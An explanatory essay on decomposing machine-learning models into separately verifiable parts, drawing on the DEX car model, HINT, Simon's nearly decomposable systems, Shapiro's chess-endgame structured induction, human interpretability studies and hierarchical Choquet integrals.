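# Decomposing Large Models into Separately Verified Subsystems

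## What it means to build a model from parts that can be checked

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets to fit data. A large language model has billions of parameters or more, and nobody can predict what it will do by reading them. One response is to build a model from smaller pieces, or take a trained model apart into them, so that experts can check each piece and then check how the pieces combine. The theory and measurements are most complete for small models that score or sort things by a handful of criteria. Work on large language models is newer and has covered much less.

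One example is a small model for judging cars, which Marko Bohanec and V. Rajkovič devised in the late 1980s to demonstrate DEX, a program that helps experts write down how they make a decision. The model takes six facts about a car: buying price, maintenance cost, number of doors, passenger capacity, boot size and safety. Each has three or four possible values, and the model rates the car as unacceptable, acceptable, good or very good.

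This model can be written as a single table with a row for each of the 1,728 possible cars. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Car Evaluation* (1997) is such a table, and it is widely used for testing learning programs. An expert checking it would have to judge 1,728 verdicts without seeing the reason for any of them. Bohanec and Rajkovič had instead worked in steps, through intermediate scores for price, comfort and technical quality. *Car Dataset* (Bohanec, 1997) sets out the four small tables, with 80 rows in total, that produce these scores and the final verdict.

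| Part | Inputs | Number of inputs | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | buying price, maintenance cost | 2 | 16 |
| Comfort | doors, passenger capacity, boot size | 3 | 36 |
| Technical quality | comfort, safety | 2 | 12 |
| Verdict | price, technical quality | 2 | 16 |

A *part* is a sub-network, function or group of parameters with its own stated job. The parts here are lookup tables, but they could also be formulas or small neural networks. A part's *fan-in* is the number of inputs it combines. The 1,728-row table is a *flat model*, meaning that it combines all six inputs in a single step.

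An *interface* consists of the values one part passes to another and what those values are supposed to mean. The price table passes on one of four words, and "high" is supposed to mean that the car is expensive to own. The table passes on "high" both for a car that is cheap to buy but very expensive to maintain and for a car with the opposite problem, so the rest of the model treats them alike. Losing this detail keeps the last table short enough to read, but it also means that a buyer who minds one kind of expense more than the other can't express that preference there.

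### Shapes and tasks

Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, in *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, use the same car example with numbers in place of words. A function u₁ turns the buying price into a score between 0 and 1, u₂ does the same for maintenance cost, and so on through u₆ for safety. A flat model then has the form

U = A(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅, u₆),

where A is some way of combining six scores into one. The stepwise model has the form

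U = A_verdict( A_price(u₁, u₂), A_technical( A_comfort(u₃, u₄, u₅), u₆ ) ).

With the kind of combining function that Bresson and colleagues study, the change of form cuts the number of weights from 62 to 12.

The nested brackets describe a *tree*, in which every part except the root passes its output to exactly one other part, and the root gives the answer. The simplest tree is a *chain*, in which each part's output is the only input to the next. If the designers decided that boot size should affect the price score as well as comfort, boot size would feed two parts and the model would no longer be a tree. It would be a *directed acyclic graph*, a network in which connections run one way and never loop back. Trees and chains are special cases of such graphs. Most large neural networks are directed acyclic graphs but not trees.

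The car model is an *aggregation tree*. It combines inputs from the leaves upward and uses all six facts in every verdict. The decision trees familiar from statistics are *routing trees*, in which an item starts at the root and the answer to each question sends it down one branch until it reaches a leaf. In a routing tree for the same cars, the first question could be whether safety is low, and the second whether the car carries only two people. A yes to either makes the car unacceptable, which settles 960 of the 1,728 cars without considering the price. *NBDT* (Wan et al., 2021) replaced the last layer of a neural network for classifying images with a routing tree, and matched or beat ordinary networks on the standard image collections CIFAR and ImageNet.

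A model's output can be used for *ranking*, which means ordering items from best to worst, or for *grouping*, which means assigning them to classes or clusters. A numerical score such as U can do both. Sorting the cars by U ranks them. Cutting the scale at fixed thresholds, so that a car belongs to class j when θⱼ ≤ U < θⱼ₊₁, groups them into ordered classes. Other groups, such as family cars, vans and sports cars, have no order. Mistakes in the order of cars within a class matter for ranking but not for grouping. Of the 1,728 cars, 1,210 are unacceptable, and a model could put those 1,210 in any order and still group every car correctly.

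### What there is to check

An expert can ask what a single part does. Does the comfort table give sensible answers for every combination of doors, seats and boot?

A *composition claim* is a statement about how the outputs of several parts combine, and it needs its own evidence. One example is the claim that no car with low safety is acceptable. Four rows of the technical-quality table have low safety, and all four give "poor". Four rows of the verdict table have poor technical quality, and all four give "unacceptable". These eight rows prove the claim for all 576 cars with low safety. The evidence is easy to collect here because the parts fit together neatly, but in general a good explanation of every part does not amount to a good explanation of the whole.

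The four tables cannot show whether the whole model is right about the world. DEX's *Example* warns that the model is meant to illustrate the method and does not evaluate cars at any realistic level. Even if someone checked all 80 rows and proved any number of claims about how they combine, the model would still be unsuitable for choosing a car.

Understanding a part is also different from proving something about it. Suppose an expert wants to be sure that extra passenger capacity never makes comfort worse. This is false for a car with two doors and a small boot, whose comfort falls from acceptable to bad when capacity rises from four people to more than four. Each of the 36 rows in the comfort table is easy to understand, but a careful reader could easily miss this fall because it is the only one among the table's 24 one-step increases in capacity. A short program would find it. If the car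 is also cheap and very safe, the same increase in capacity lowers the verdict from good to unacceptable.

This may or may not be an error. Five people in a two-door car with no room for their bags are not comfortable, and the designers may have intended the table to reflect that. In that case the table is right and the expert asked for the wrong property. Only someone who understands what comfort is supposed to mean can decide, and the proof can't help them. Conversely, a computer can go through the flat table and prove that low safety always leads to an unacceptable car, but a person who reads that result will learn nothing about how the model reaches that conclusion.

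### Designing the parts, or finding them

Bohanec and Rajkovič chose the parts before building the model. Zupan, Bohanec and colleagues (1997) report in *Machine Learning by Function Decomposition* that people had by then used DEX this way on more than fifty real decision problems. Designers don't have to fill in the parts by hand. Bresson and colleagues let experts draw the tree and use training to set the numbers inside each part, under constraints that guarantee, for instance, that a better score on one criterion never lowers the total. That guarantee rules out rows like the odd one in the comfort table, which may or may not be desirable.

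The other route is to start from a finished model with no visible parts and look for them. Zupan and colleagues tried this on the cars. They gave their program, HINT, the flat table and none of the designers' structure. HINT takes a few inputs, say buying price and maintenance cost, which have 16 combinations of values. It compares the verdicts for these combinations across all 108 settings of the other four inputs and merges combinations whose verdicts agree everywhere. This leaves four groups, which become the values of a new intermediate score. HINT chooses the inputs that need the fewest such values, then repeats the procedure on the smaller tables that result.

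The program recovered the designers' tree, except that it split comfort into two steps, first combining doors with capacity and then adding the boot. It did not recover the names, and labeled the new scores c1 to c4. Zupan, Bratko and colleagues report in *Induction of Concept Hierarchies from Noisy Data* that people had to work out that c2 stood for overall cost and c3 for technical characteristics.

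No such method could recover all of the original design from inputs and verdicts alone. Bohanec's comfort table distinguishes good comfort from very good comfort, but the technical-quality table treats the two identically, so the distinction never affects a verdict. The cars were also a favourable case, because the data had no errors, covered every possible car and had been generated from a tree. On an artificial puzzle called MONK2, whose rule does not divide as neatly into parts, HINT found a hierarchy that restated the rule in terms of counting, with parts quite unlike the original definition.

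A trained neural network is much harder to take apart. It has far too many possible inputs to tabulate, its parameters come without labels, and it is not obvious what would count as success. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify, compare or compose explanations of a network's internals. Their framework requires a model's decomposition to be consistent with its observed behaviour. Roughly, working out what each piece does and combining the answers must give what the whole model does. The eight-row argument about unsafe cars passes that test trivially.

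### From nearly decomposable systems to auditable experts

The idea is older than machine learning. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why people can understand complicated systems, and part of his answer was that many of them are *nearly decomposable*. He described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms are insulated well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the temperature is nearly even within each room, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

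Simon concluded from this that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate. Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building. He also stated the condition mathematically, using a matrix of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room side by side. The system is nearly decomposable if all the large entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In terms of the car model, the blocks are the parts and the room temperature is the interface.

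Another of Simon's examples shows how much this can save. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. The gain depends entirely on each dial's click being reliable whatever the positions of the other nine. Checking a model part by part similarly depends on the check of each part being reliable whatever the other parts are doing.

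Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of the systems one can imagine, though he thought them common in nature. He also declined to settle whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only looks hierarchical because we miss the parts that aren't. The same doubt applies to neural networks, since nobody designed the divisions within them. Individual artificial neurons often take part in several unrelated functions, which has led many researchers to conclude that networks have no modular organisation. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked instead at subspaces, which are directions across many neurons. In vision models, language models and recurrent networks trained on several tasks, they often found clearly separate functions at that level even where no single neuron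 was specialised. Networks may therefore have modules, but the boundaries between them do not run between neurons. Finding such a subspace is still a long way from having a part that an expert can certify.

Programmers reached a similar idea because they needed to keep large programs manageable. In modular programming, each module has a declared interface, and a programmer can test or replace one module without reading the others. Modular programs can still have the problem of meaning, since many ordinary bugs are variables that no longer hold what their names suggest. In the 1980s, A. D. Shapiro applied the approach to machine learning in a method called structured induction, in which a person divides a problem into subproblems and a program learns rules for each. Zupan and colleagues report that this method was about as accurate as learning without dividing the problem, and that its models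 were simpler and easier to follow.

In the forum post *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, written when GPT-3 was the familiar example of a large language model, machine-learning engineer Nathan Helm-Burger proposed building very large networks from parts that people could check. He started from mixture-of-experts networks, in which a routing step sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Engineers normally choose the number and size of the experts for performance. Helm-Burger suggested splitting the network past the best-performing point, until each expert was small enough for a person to audit, and limiting what the experts could pass to one another so that people could understand those messages too. He called the resulting loss of performance an "interpretability tax" and thought that even a company focused on short-term profit might accept it if it were small.

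He imagined a future model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At the time, researchers had understood one piece of a vision network well enough to rebuild it by hand. That piece had about 50,000 parameters, according to the summary he had read, and he hoped for 500,000 within a couple of years. Dividing the imagined model into pieces of that size would produce 600 million of them, which he conceded was far too many. He therefore aimed for 500,000 pieces of 500,000 parameters each, which meant that compression and abstraction methods would first have to shrink the model about a thousandfold. Even then, an expert who audited one piece per working day would need about two thousand years, not counting the time to check the connections between pieces.

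Helm-Burger considered two ways to build a model from parts that can be checked. A method like that of Wan et al. works on a network that is already trained, but it reorganises only the last layer and leaves the earlier layers opaque. The alternative is to make the whole network a routing tree, or a directed acyclic graph if some branches have to cross, with each branch handling its own share of the data. An engineer could then remove a troublesome branch and retrain only that branch. To test whether people understood a module, he proposed that they rebuild it themselves, substitute their version and see whether the network, after some further training, performed about as well as before. He had no results for language models. He had run the code for one existing tree method on simple tables of data, and the first step of his plan was to convert a small version of GPT-2.

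## Why smaller parts are easier for people to check

The most obvious reason to prefer small parts is that they give an expert fewer cases to check. In the car model, the comfort table has 36 rows, while the flat table has 1,728. The expert also has to keep several values in mind to judge each row, and smaller tables have fewer values per row. If the part is a formula or a set of rules, the expert has to work through it by hand on cases that nobody has written out, which is easier when the part is small.

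### Memory, inputs and cases

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments in which people repeated back lists of digits, letters or words. They managed about seven items, almost regardless of how much information each carried. Miller called these items chunks. A familiar word can be one chunk, so people who group letters into words can repeat many more letters.

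Designers of tree-shaped models used this to limit the number of inputs to each node. In the analytic hierarchy process, a method for ranking options, people arrange their criteria in a tree and compare the criteria under each node in pairs. Saaty and Ozdemir (2003), in *Why the Magic Number Seven Plus or Minus Two*, argued for comparing no more than about seven at a time, because with more it becomes hard to find the judgement that is inconsistent with the rest.

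Later estimates of working memory are lower. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, argued that people reach seven by silently rehearsing and grouping items, and that without these strategies they hold three to five chunks. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, studied a task closer to checking. They asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. Accuracy fell between three variables and four, and people did no better than chance with five.

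These numbers describe what people can hold or relate in their heads, but a checker can use paper, so none of them is a rule for the size of a model. They also don't reflect how many values each input can take. A lookup table with seven three-valued inputs has 2,187 rows, more than the flat table for the cars, even though its fan-in is within Miller's limit. A weighted sum of the same inputs has only seven weights, and most people could read it in a minute. Even a small fan-in doesn't guarantee that a table is easy to check. The comfort table has three inputs, and its one odd row is still easy to miss.

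Counting lookup-table rows shows the benefits and drawbacks of splitting a model. Suppose a model takes thirteen yes-or-no facts as input, and each part is a table that passes on a single yes or no.

| Fan-in | Parts | Rows per part | Rows in total | Interfaces between parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (flat) | 1 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 128 | 256 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 96 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 3 |
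| 3 | 6 | 8 | 48 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 11 |

Nearly all of the reduction in rows comes from the first split. Going from a fan-in of three to a fan-in of two removes no more rows, and it leaves the expert with eleven intermediate meanings to check instead of five. Many rules also can't be split into parts that each pass on a single yes or no. For example, to decide whether at least seven of the thirteen facts are true, a part would have to pass on a count.

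### Shapiro's chess endgames

By the early 1980s, programs could learn decision trees from examples, and the trees were often accurate but unreadable. Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, repeats the AI researcher Donald Michie's description of one such tree, which was correct for every position in a chess endgame but "just a total blackout" to chess experts. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, wanted trees that were both correct and "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand a tree and check it by applying it mentally to any case.

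His method, structured induction, starts with a chess expert who names the features that decide whether White wins. Features that a programmer can code directly become inputs. Any other feature becomes a subproblem, which the expert splits into further features until the programmer can code everything at the bottom. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies example positions for each subproblem, with the right answers, and a learning program called ID3 builds a small decision tree from them. The expert looks for positions that the tree gets wrong and adds them to the examples. Once the expert is satisfied, the tree gets a name, and the level above uses its answer as if it were a simple feature. According to Gaines, the working limits were about seven features for each subproblem and a screenful of program code for each feature.

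Shapiro tried this on two endgames. The easier one, king and pawn against a lone king with Black to move, has 83,622 legal positions. Tim Niblett, acting as the expert, split it into five subproblems. The resulting trees had between 7 and 20 nodes each, and together they classified every position correctly. Each tree was a single trunk with short side branches, so a reader could take one question at a time, and each answer either gave the tree's result or led to the next question.

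In the harder endgame, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. There are 209,718 legal positions, and Shapiro knew of no written rules for telling which ones White wins. He and two students at the University of Illinois, none of them a strong player, split the problem into nine subproblems. Danny Kopec, a US national master, then supplied batches of positions chosen to break the result, which exposed 23 bugs.

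All this happened before anyone had a full list of correct answers. When a computer enumeration of every position became available, Shapiro used it to score the versions he had saved. The first, after four weeks' work, got 1,918 positions wrong. Later versions got 227, 69 and finally 15 wrong, after six more weeks. The last 15 errors took two hours to fix, because the program could print every question it had applied to a position, level by level, with the answer to each, so the expert could see which part had failed. Equally subtle errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long. This is only one case, and the team had plenty of practice by then, but it is a direct example of small parts helping someone find a fault.

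For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 the same 36 basic features without the expert's split and generated 50 trees of about 96 nodes each. These trees were also correct for every position, and on average they took about 15% less computation to run. Gaines counts 122 nodes across the nine small trees, so splitting the problem did not make the model smaller overall. It did reduce the number of examples needed, from about 175 to 61. When ID3 received only those 61 examples and no split, its trees were right about 72% of the time, compared with 62% for always answering "White wins". The expert's split therefore provided a good deal of information that was not in the examples.

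Shapiro rated the readability of the unsplit trees as poor, the split trees for the easier endgame as good, and those for the harder endgame as excellent. For the easier endgame, he explained, the team had a complete answer key from the start and kept adjusting the features to remove individual errors. The trees stayed short, but the features inside them became "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the harder endgame, each feature had to make sense to the experts, because only they could say what was wrong with it. Limiting the size of a part does little to make it easier to check if the difficulty can move into its inputs.

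Gaines found even the nine small trees fairly difficult to understand. He used a format in which a default answer holds unless an exception applies, and ran his own learning program on all 3,196 combinations of features that occur in the harder endgame. The program had no access to the experts' subproblems, yet it produced a model about as simple as theirs. He concluded that most of the experts' knowledge lay in their choice of features, the 36 questions they asked about a position, and less in how they had divided the problem. He was judging simplicity by eye, and he still wanted chess experts to examine the rarer exceptions. If he is right, though, splitting a problem matters less than having someone who can choose the right features.

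There may be no expert who can divide some problems into parts. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) studied the endgame of king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three responded, and all three asked that nobody make public use of their comments. Dividing up a problem was still a job for human experts, and even the best in the world could hardly begin to divide this one.

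### Experiments with readers

A ranking by the person who built the trees is weak evidence that other people can use them. Later researchers tested usability directly by giving people small models and counting how often they worked out the right answer.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 1,000 participants worked through decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into probabilities) and very small neural networks by hand. They either worked out a model's output on a given input, or were given the output and had to work out what would happen if the input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons required rose. They did best with decision trees and worst with neural networks. The networks had to be tiny for anyone to attempt this,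 so the results are weak evidence about a part with 500,000 parameters, the size that Helm-Burger hoped an expert could audit.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested how intermediate concepts affect people's use of a set of rules. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and gave them if-then rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict an output, check a suggested one, or decide whether a change to the input would alter it. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same terms recurred. Accuracy changed little, but people took longer with more complex rules, and new concepts slowed them down more than repeated terms did. People were also slower when a concept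 had its own definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions wherever they were needed.

This result counts less against models built from named parts than it first seems to, even though every interface in them is a newly defined concept. The rule sets were short, so a definition saved the reader very little repetition, and the concepts had no meaning outside the experiment. "Comfort" is easier to work with because people already know roughly what it should depend on. This suggests that an intermediate concept takes some effort to understand, and is worth that effort only if it is familiar or replaces a lot of detail.

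People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the main design, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of one of two models, which used either two features or eight but were otherwise equivalent. Some participants could see how the model weighed the features, and others saw only its prediction. People who could see inside the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see inside a model were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, such as a badly wrong price for an unusual apartment. The paper attributes this to information overload.

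This is the most worrying of these results for anyone who wants experts to certify parts, because a check is meant to catch mistakes. But the participants were members of the public making quick estimates, and an expert with a week and a list of odd cases might do much better. Kopec, who set out to break the chess trees, found 23 bugs.

The most recent of these studies, *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), compares two versions of a system that decides what a robot should do next in a conversation with several people. The flat version chooses in one step among ten combinations of what kind of remark to make and whether to address one person or the group. The hierarchical version is a routing tree that decides separately, for instance, whether to start a new topic or respond to an earlier remark, what kind of remark to make, and whom to address. The two versions did not differ significantly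 in how well they matched the behaviour in the recorded conversations.

To explain a choice, Nigro and colleagues fitted small decision trees to the neural network's outputs. They used a single tree for the flat network and a separate tree for each decision in the hierarchical one. A language model then turned the path through these trees into ordinary prose. The researchers showed the explanations to 20 people online, along with short videos of the robot talking to two people.

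| Measure | Hierarchical | Flat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (mean) | 3.59 | 3.34 | no significant difference |
| The researchers' own questions (mean) | 4.28 | 4.18 | no significant difference |
| Choice between the two, in 80 comparisons | 45 | 23 | significant (p = 0.014) |
| Predicting what the robot would do | comparable | comparable | no significant difference |

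In the remaining 12 comparisons, people judged both explanations equally good or rejected both. When they saw the two side by side, they preferred the hierarchical explanation about twice as often as the flat one. Neither explanation helped them predict the robot's behavior, since they predicted about as well with no explanation. The abstract describes the hierarchical explanations as "rated as more helpful", which is more than the ratings support.

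The study had 20 people, each of whom saw two videos per type of explanation in the prediction task, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nigro and colleagues also point out that several actions were often reasonable at once, which makes the robot hard for anyone to predict. People may have preferred the hierarchical explanations because they drew on several trees and seemed more thorough, rather than because they were easier to understand. Some evidence suggests that explanations can persuade people without informing them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

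### Parts that come with a story

Most people trust a car without having checked it or being able to predict what its engine computer will do. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) argues that this kind of trust comes from engineers building each subsystem together with a simple and accurate story about it. A story is accurate if someone who treats the subsystem as if it were as simple as the story will not be harmed or surprised. For example, someone building a shed needs to know that a length of timber is strong, can be cut and won't bend, but can ignore how the sawmill produced it.

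Flint calls a thing together with its story an abstraction layer. He defines an artifact as comprehensible if it has a simple and accurate story and consists of parts that are themselves comprehensible, joined by a limited amount of extra construction, which he calls glue. A sceptic can test the story of any subsystem by reading the stories of its parts, and never has to understand more than a fixed amount of glue at a time. The chess trees had much the same structure, in that each subproblem had a name and anyone who doubted an answer could look one level down.

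In machine learning, Flint says, training searches through an enormous number of possible networks for one that scores well, and nothing in the search favours networks whose workings are simple to explain. He imagines a network that has learned to sort lists of numbers and has passed every test. If lives depended on it, he would still want to take it apart, because there will always be a list longer than any he tried. He thinks it is much harder to write an explanation after training than to build the network and its explanation together.

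Flint is especially wary of stories that describe only a network's outputs. Mike Wu and colleagues had trained medical networks so that a small decision tree could imitate them closely, and the tree agreed with the network on about 85–90% of test cases. Flint objects that the tree gives no insight into how the network works and doesn't help with the cases where the two disagree. The same objection applies to the explanations of the robot's behaviour, which also come from trees fitted to a network's outputs. The hierarchical version does make the sequence of decisions shown, but the reasons given for each decision may not reflect how the network made it.

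An episode from Flint's own programming shows how a story can fail at an interface. He was writing a script that called a Google cloud service, which kept returning an error code that by convention means "access forbidden". He spent some time trying to repair his login before he discovered, by trying projects that did and did not exist, that the service also returned this code when a project did not exist yet. His script and the service both worked as intended, but he had misinterpreted the error code that passed between them.

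He also warns against dividing up a system too early. Software teams sometimes settle on an elaborate set of modules before they have built anything, and the modules then reflect what the team imagined the problem to be. He thinks people learn where the natural divisions are by building, so they should expect to redraw them.

Niblett's split of the easier chess endgame needed a repair of this kind. White can win that endgame either by running the pawn to the end of the board or by bringing the king to a commanding square in front of it, and different subproblems deal with the two plans. Someone had already proved that the answers to the subproblems settle every position when it is White's turn, but Shapiro found that they do not when it is Black's turn. In a few positions Black has one move that stops the pawn and another that stops the king, but none that stops both. White wins these positions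 even though the correct answer to each subproblem is that Black can defend. Checking the small trees one at a time would never have revealed the problem, because each tree was correct. To fix it, the team had to add a sixth feature at the top level, which they called "interfere".

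## Grouping parameters by design in a tree of small functions

The chess trees and the car tables pass words or yes-or-no answers from one part to the next. Models that score items usually pass numbers, so each part needs a formula that combines a few scores into one. The formula has to be readable to an expert and flexible enough to express what the expert thinks.

### From a weighted average to the Choquet integral

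The simplest formula is a weighted average, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If safety has a weight of 0.3, raising the safety score by 0.1 always raises the total by 0.03, however the car does on everything else. This makes the formula easy to read but limits the preferences it can represent. Bresson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who prefers a car that scores 0.4 on both of two criteria to a car that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. A weighted average gives the balanced car 0.4 and the two lopsided cars w₁ and w₂. To match the buyer's preference, both weights would have to be below 0.4, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

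The *Choquet integral* avoids this problem by giving a weight to every set of inputs, as well as to each input alone. Gustave Choquet introduced it in 1953. *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010) traces its use for decisions with several criteria to the early 1990s.

Write μ(S) for the weight of a set S. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding an input to a set never lowers its weight. Two inputs can weigh more together than the sum of their separate weights, if each is of little use without the other, or less, if one can stand in for the other. The integral is

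C(a) = Σᵢ (a₍ᵢ₎ − a₍ᵢ₋₁₎) · μ(Sᵢ),

where a₍₁₎ ≤ a₍₂₎ ≤ … are the scores in increasing order, a₍₀₎ = 0, and Sᵢ contains the inputs from the i-th lowest score upward.

Suppose that the comfort node in the car model has these weights, which are invented for the example:

| Set of inputs | Weight |
|---|---|
| doors | 0.2 |
| capacity | 0.3 |
| boot | 0.3 |
| doors and capacity | 0.5 |
| doors and boot | 0.4 |
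| capacity and boot | 0.9 |

A car scores 0.5 for doors, 0.9 for capacity and 0.2 for boot size. All three scores reach 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Doors and capacity both reach 0.5, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Only capacity reaches 0.9, which adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The comfort score is the sum, 0.47.

A *2-additive* Choquet integral allows interactions only between pairs of inputs. It has the form

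C(a) = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ [ pᵢⱼ · min(aᵢ, aⱼ) + qᵢⱼ · max(aᵢ, aⱼ) ],

where none of the weights is negative and together they add up to 1. A minimum term is high only if both scores are high, so it suits inputs that need each other. A maximum term is high if either score is, so it suits inputs that can replace each other. The comfort weights in the example fit this form:

0.1 doors + 0.3 capacity + 0.2 boot + 0.3 min(capacity, boot) + 0.1 max(doors, boot).

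Room for five people is worth less if their bags don't fit, and rear doors make it easier to put bags on the back seat. For the same car, the terms are 0.05, 0.27, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05, which again add up to 0.47.

As long as the boot has the lowest score and capacity the highest, this formula is an ordinary weighted average, with weights of 0.2 on doors, 0.3 on capacity and 0.5 on the boot. A slightly larger boot therefore improves this car more than the same gain in capacity. If the boot had the highest of the three scores, its weight would be only 0.3. An expert can tell which weights apply to any car just by ranking its scores.

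Taking the minimum of two scores makes sense only if they are on a common scale, so that a 0.5 for capacity is as satisfactory as a 0.5 for the boot. This applies at every interface in the tree, so equal comfort and safety scores must also be equally satisfactory when the next node combines them.

### Counting parameters

A general Choquet integral has one weight for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of its n inputs. The weights of the empty set and the full set are always 0 and 1, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 parameters, or 62 for the flat car model. In the tree, the three nodes with two inputs have 2 parameters each and the comfort node has 6, for a total of 12.

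The 2-additive form starts out much smaller, with n² weights. Some of these are redundant because min(a, b) + max(a, b) equals a + b, and only n(n + 1)/2 − 1 can vary independently. The flat car model has 20 independent weights and the tree has 11, a far smaller reduction than the drop from 62 to 12. The same comparison for sixteen inputs follows.

| Shape | Nodes | Nodes on the longest path | Parameters, general | Parameters, 2-additive |
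|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (fan-in 16) | 1 | 1 | 65,534 | 135 |
| Fan-in 4 | 5 | 2 | 70 | 45 |
| Fan-in 2, balanced | 15 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Fan-in 2, chain | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

Limiting the flat model to pairs removes more than 65,000 parameters, and using a tree then removes at most 105 more. The stronger reason to use a tree with 2-additive nodes is that it lets an expert look at a few inputs at a time.

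The chain adds one new input at each step. It has as many parameters as the balanced tree but is much deeper. If every node takes a plain average, each input to the balanced tree has one sixteenth of the total weight. In the chain, the input nearest the root has half of it and the two deepest inputs have 1/32,768 each. Training can change these weights, but a deep input has a large effect only if every node on its path passes it on.

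Bresson and colleagues describe tree models as strictly more expressive than flat ones. This is true of trees as a class, since a flat model is a tree with a single node, but any particular tree rules out some flat models. For example, the car tree cannot make buying price matter more in cars with large boots while making maintenance cost matter more in cars with many seats, because the price node has already merged the two costs.

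The designer therefore has to decide which interactions matter. *Towards the Use of Decision Models (Hierarchy of Choquet Integrals)* (Labreuche, 2024) uses the example of choosing a tracking system for air traffic. Each system is measured on position error, heading error and completeness, separately for commercial and recreational aircraft, which gives six numbers. If the designer groups these by type of aircraft, one node can express that position and heading errors are worse together for commercial aircraft. To express that a good system needs low position error for both types, the designer can group the numbers by measure instead.

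### Asking an expert for the weights

Experts can supply the weights without training data. *BACQ* (Barbaresco, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) describes a French project for comparing quantum computers. The project uses MYRIAD-Q, a tool from the technology company Thales for building Choquet trees. For each measurement, an expert chooses a level that is not satisfactory at all, which scores 0, and a level that is good enough, which scores 1. These two reference points put all the measurements on a common scale. Scores can exceed 1, because nobody knows how good future machines will be.

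In their worked example, one measurement is the size of the largest problem of a certain kind that a machine can optimise. The expert considers the values 0, 17, 70, 140 and 1,000, and rates each increase from one value to the next on a six-point scale from "very weak" to "extreme". The four increases get 2, 4, 4 and 5 points. Dividing the running totals by 15 gives scores of 0.133, 0.4, 0.667 and 1, so the increase from 140 to 1,000 adds only a third of the maximum score.

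To set the weights at a node, the expert compares imaginary machines. One is bad on every input, and each of the others is good on one or two inputs and bad on the rest. A node with two inputs requires four such machines, and one with three requires seven. A flat model of the six car criteria would require the expert to order 22 imaginary cars at once, while the car tree never requires ordering more than seven.

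The worked example combines two types of optimisation problem. The expert considers a machine that is good only at the harder type almost as valuable as one that is good at both, because machines that do well on one usually do well on the other. The software turns this judgement into a maximum term. It displays the importance of each input and their interaction on gauges, and draws a pie chart with a slice for each term in the formula. A designer may have a maximum term because one strength makes up for the lack of another, or because the measurements overlap so much that the designer doesn't want to count them twice. The chart doesn't show which reason applies, and an expert checking the node would need to know.

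### Learning the weights inside a fixed tree

When there are examples to learn from, training can set the weights instead. To do this, Bresson and colleagues built NEUR-HCI, which turns an expert's tree into a neural network with the same shape.

Each leaf becomes a *utility module*, which converts a raw measurement x into a score between 0 and 1:

u(x) = Σₖ rₖ / (1 + exp(−(ηₖx − βₖ))).

Each term is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to rₖ. The slopes ηₖ and the rₖ are all positive, and the rₖ add up to 1, so the total rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. If a lower value is better, as with price, the system first reverses the sign of the measurement. Bresson and colleagues inferred from the data whether higher or lower values were better, and an expert would want to check those choices.

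Each inner node becomes a *Choquet module*, a small network with n² hidden units for n inputs. Each input has one unit, and each pair of inputs has two, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Training adjusts an unrestricted number z for each weight. The module computes ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is a valid Choquet integral for any values of z.

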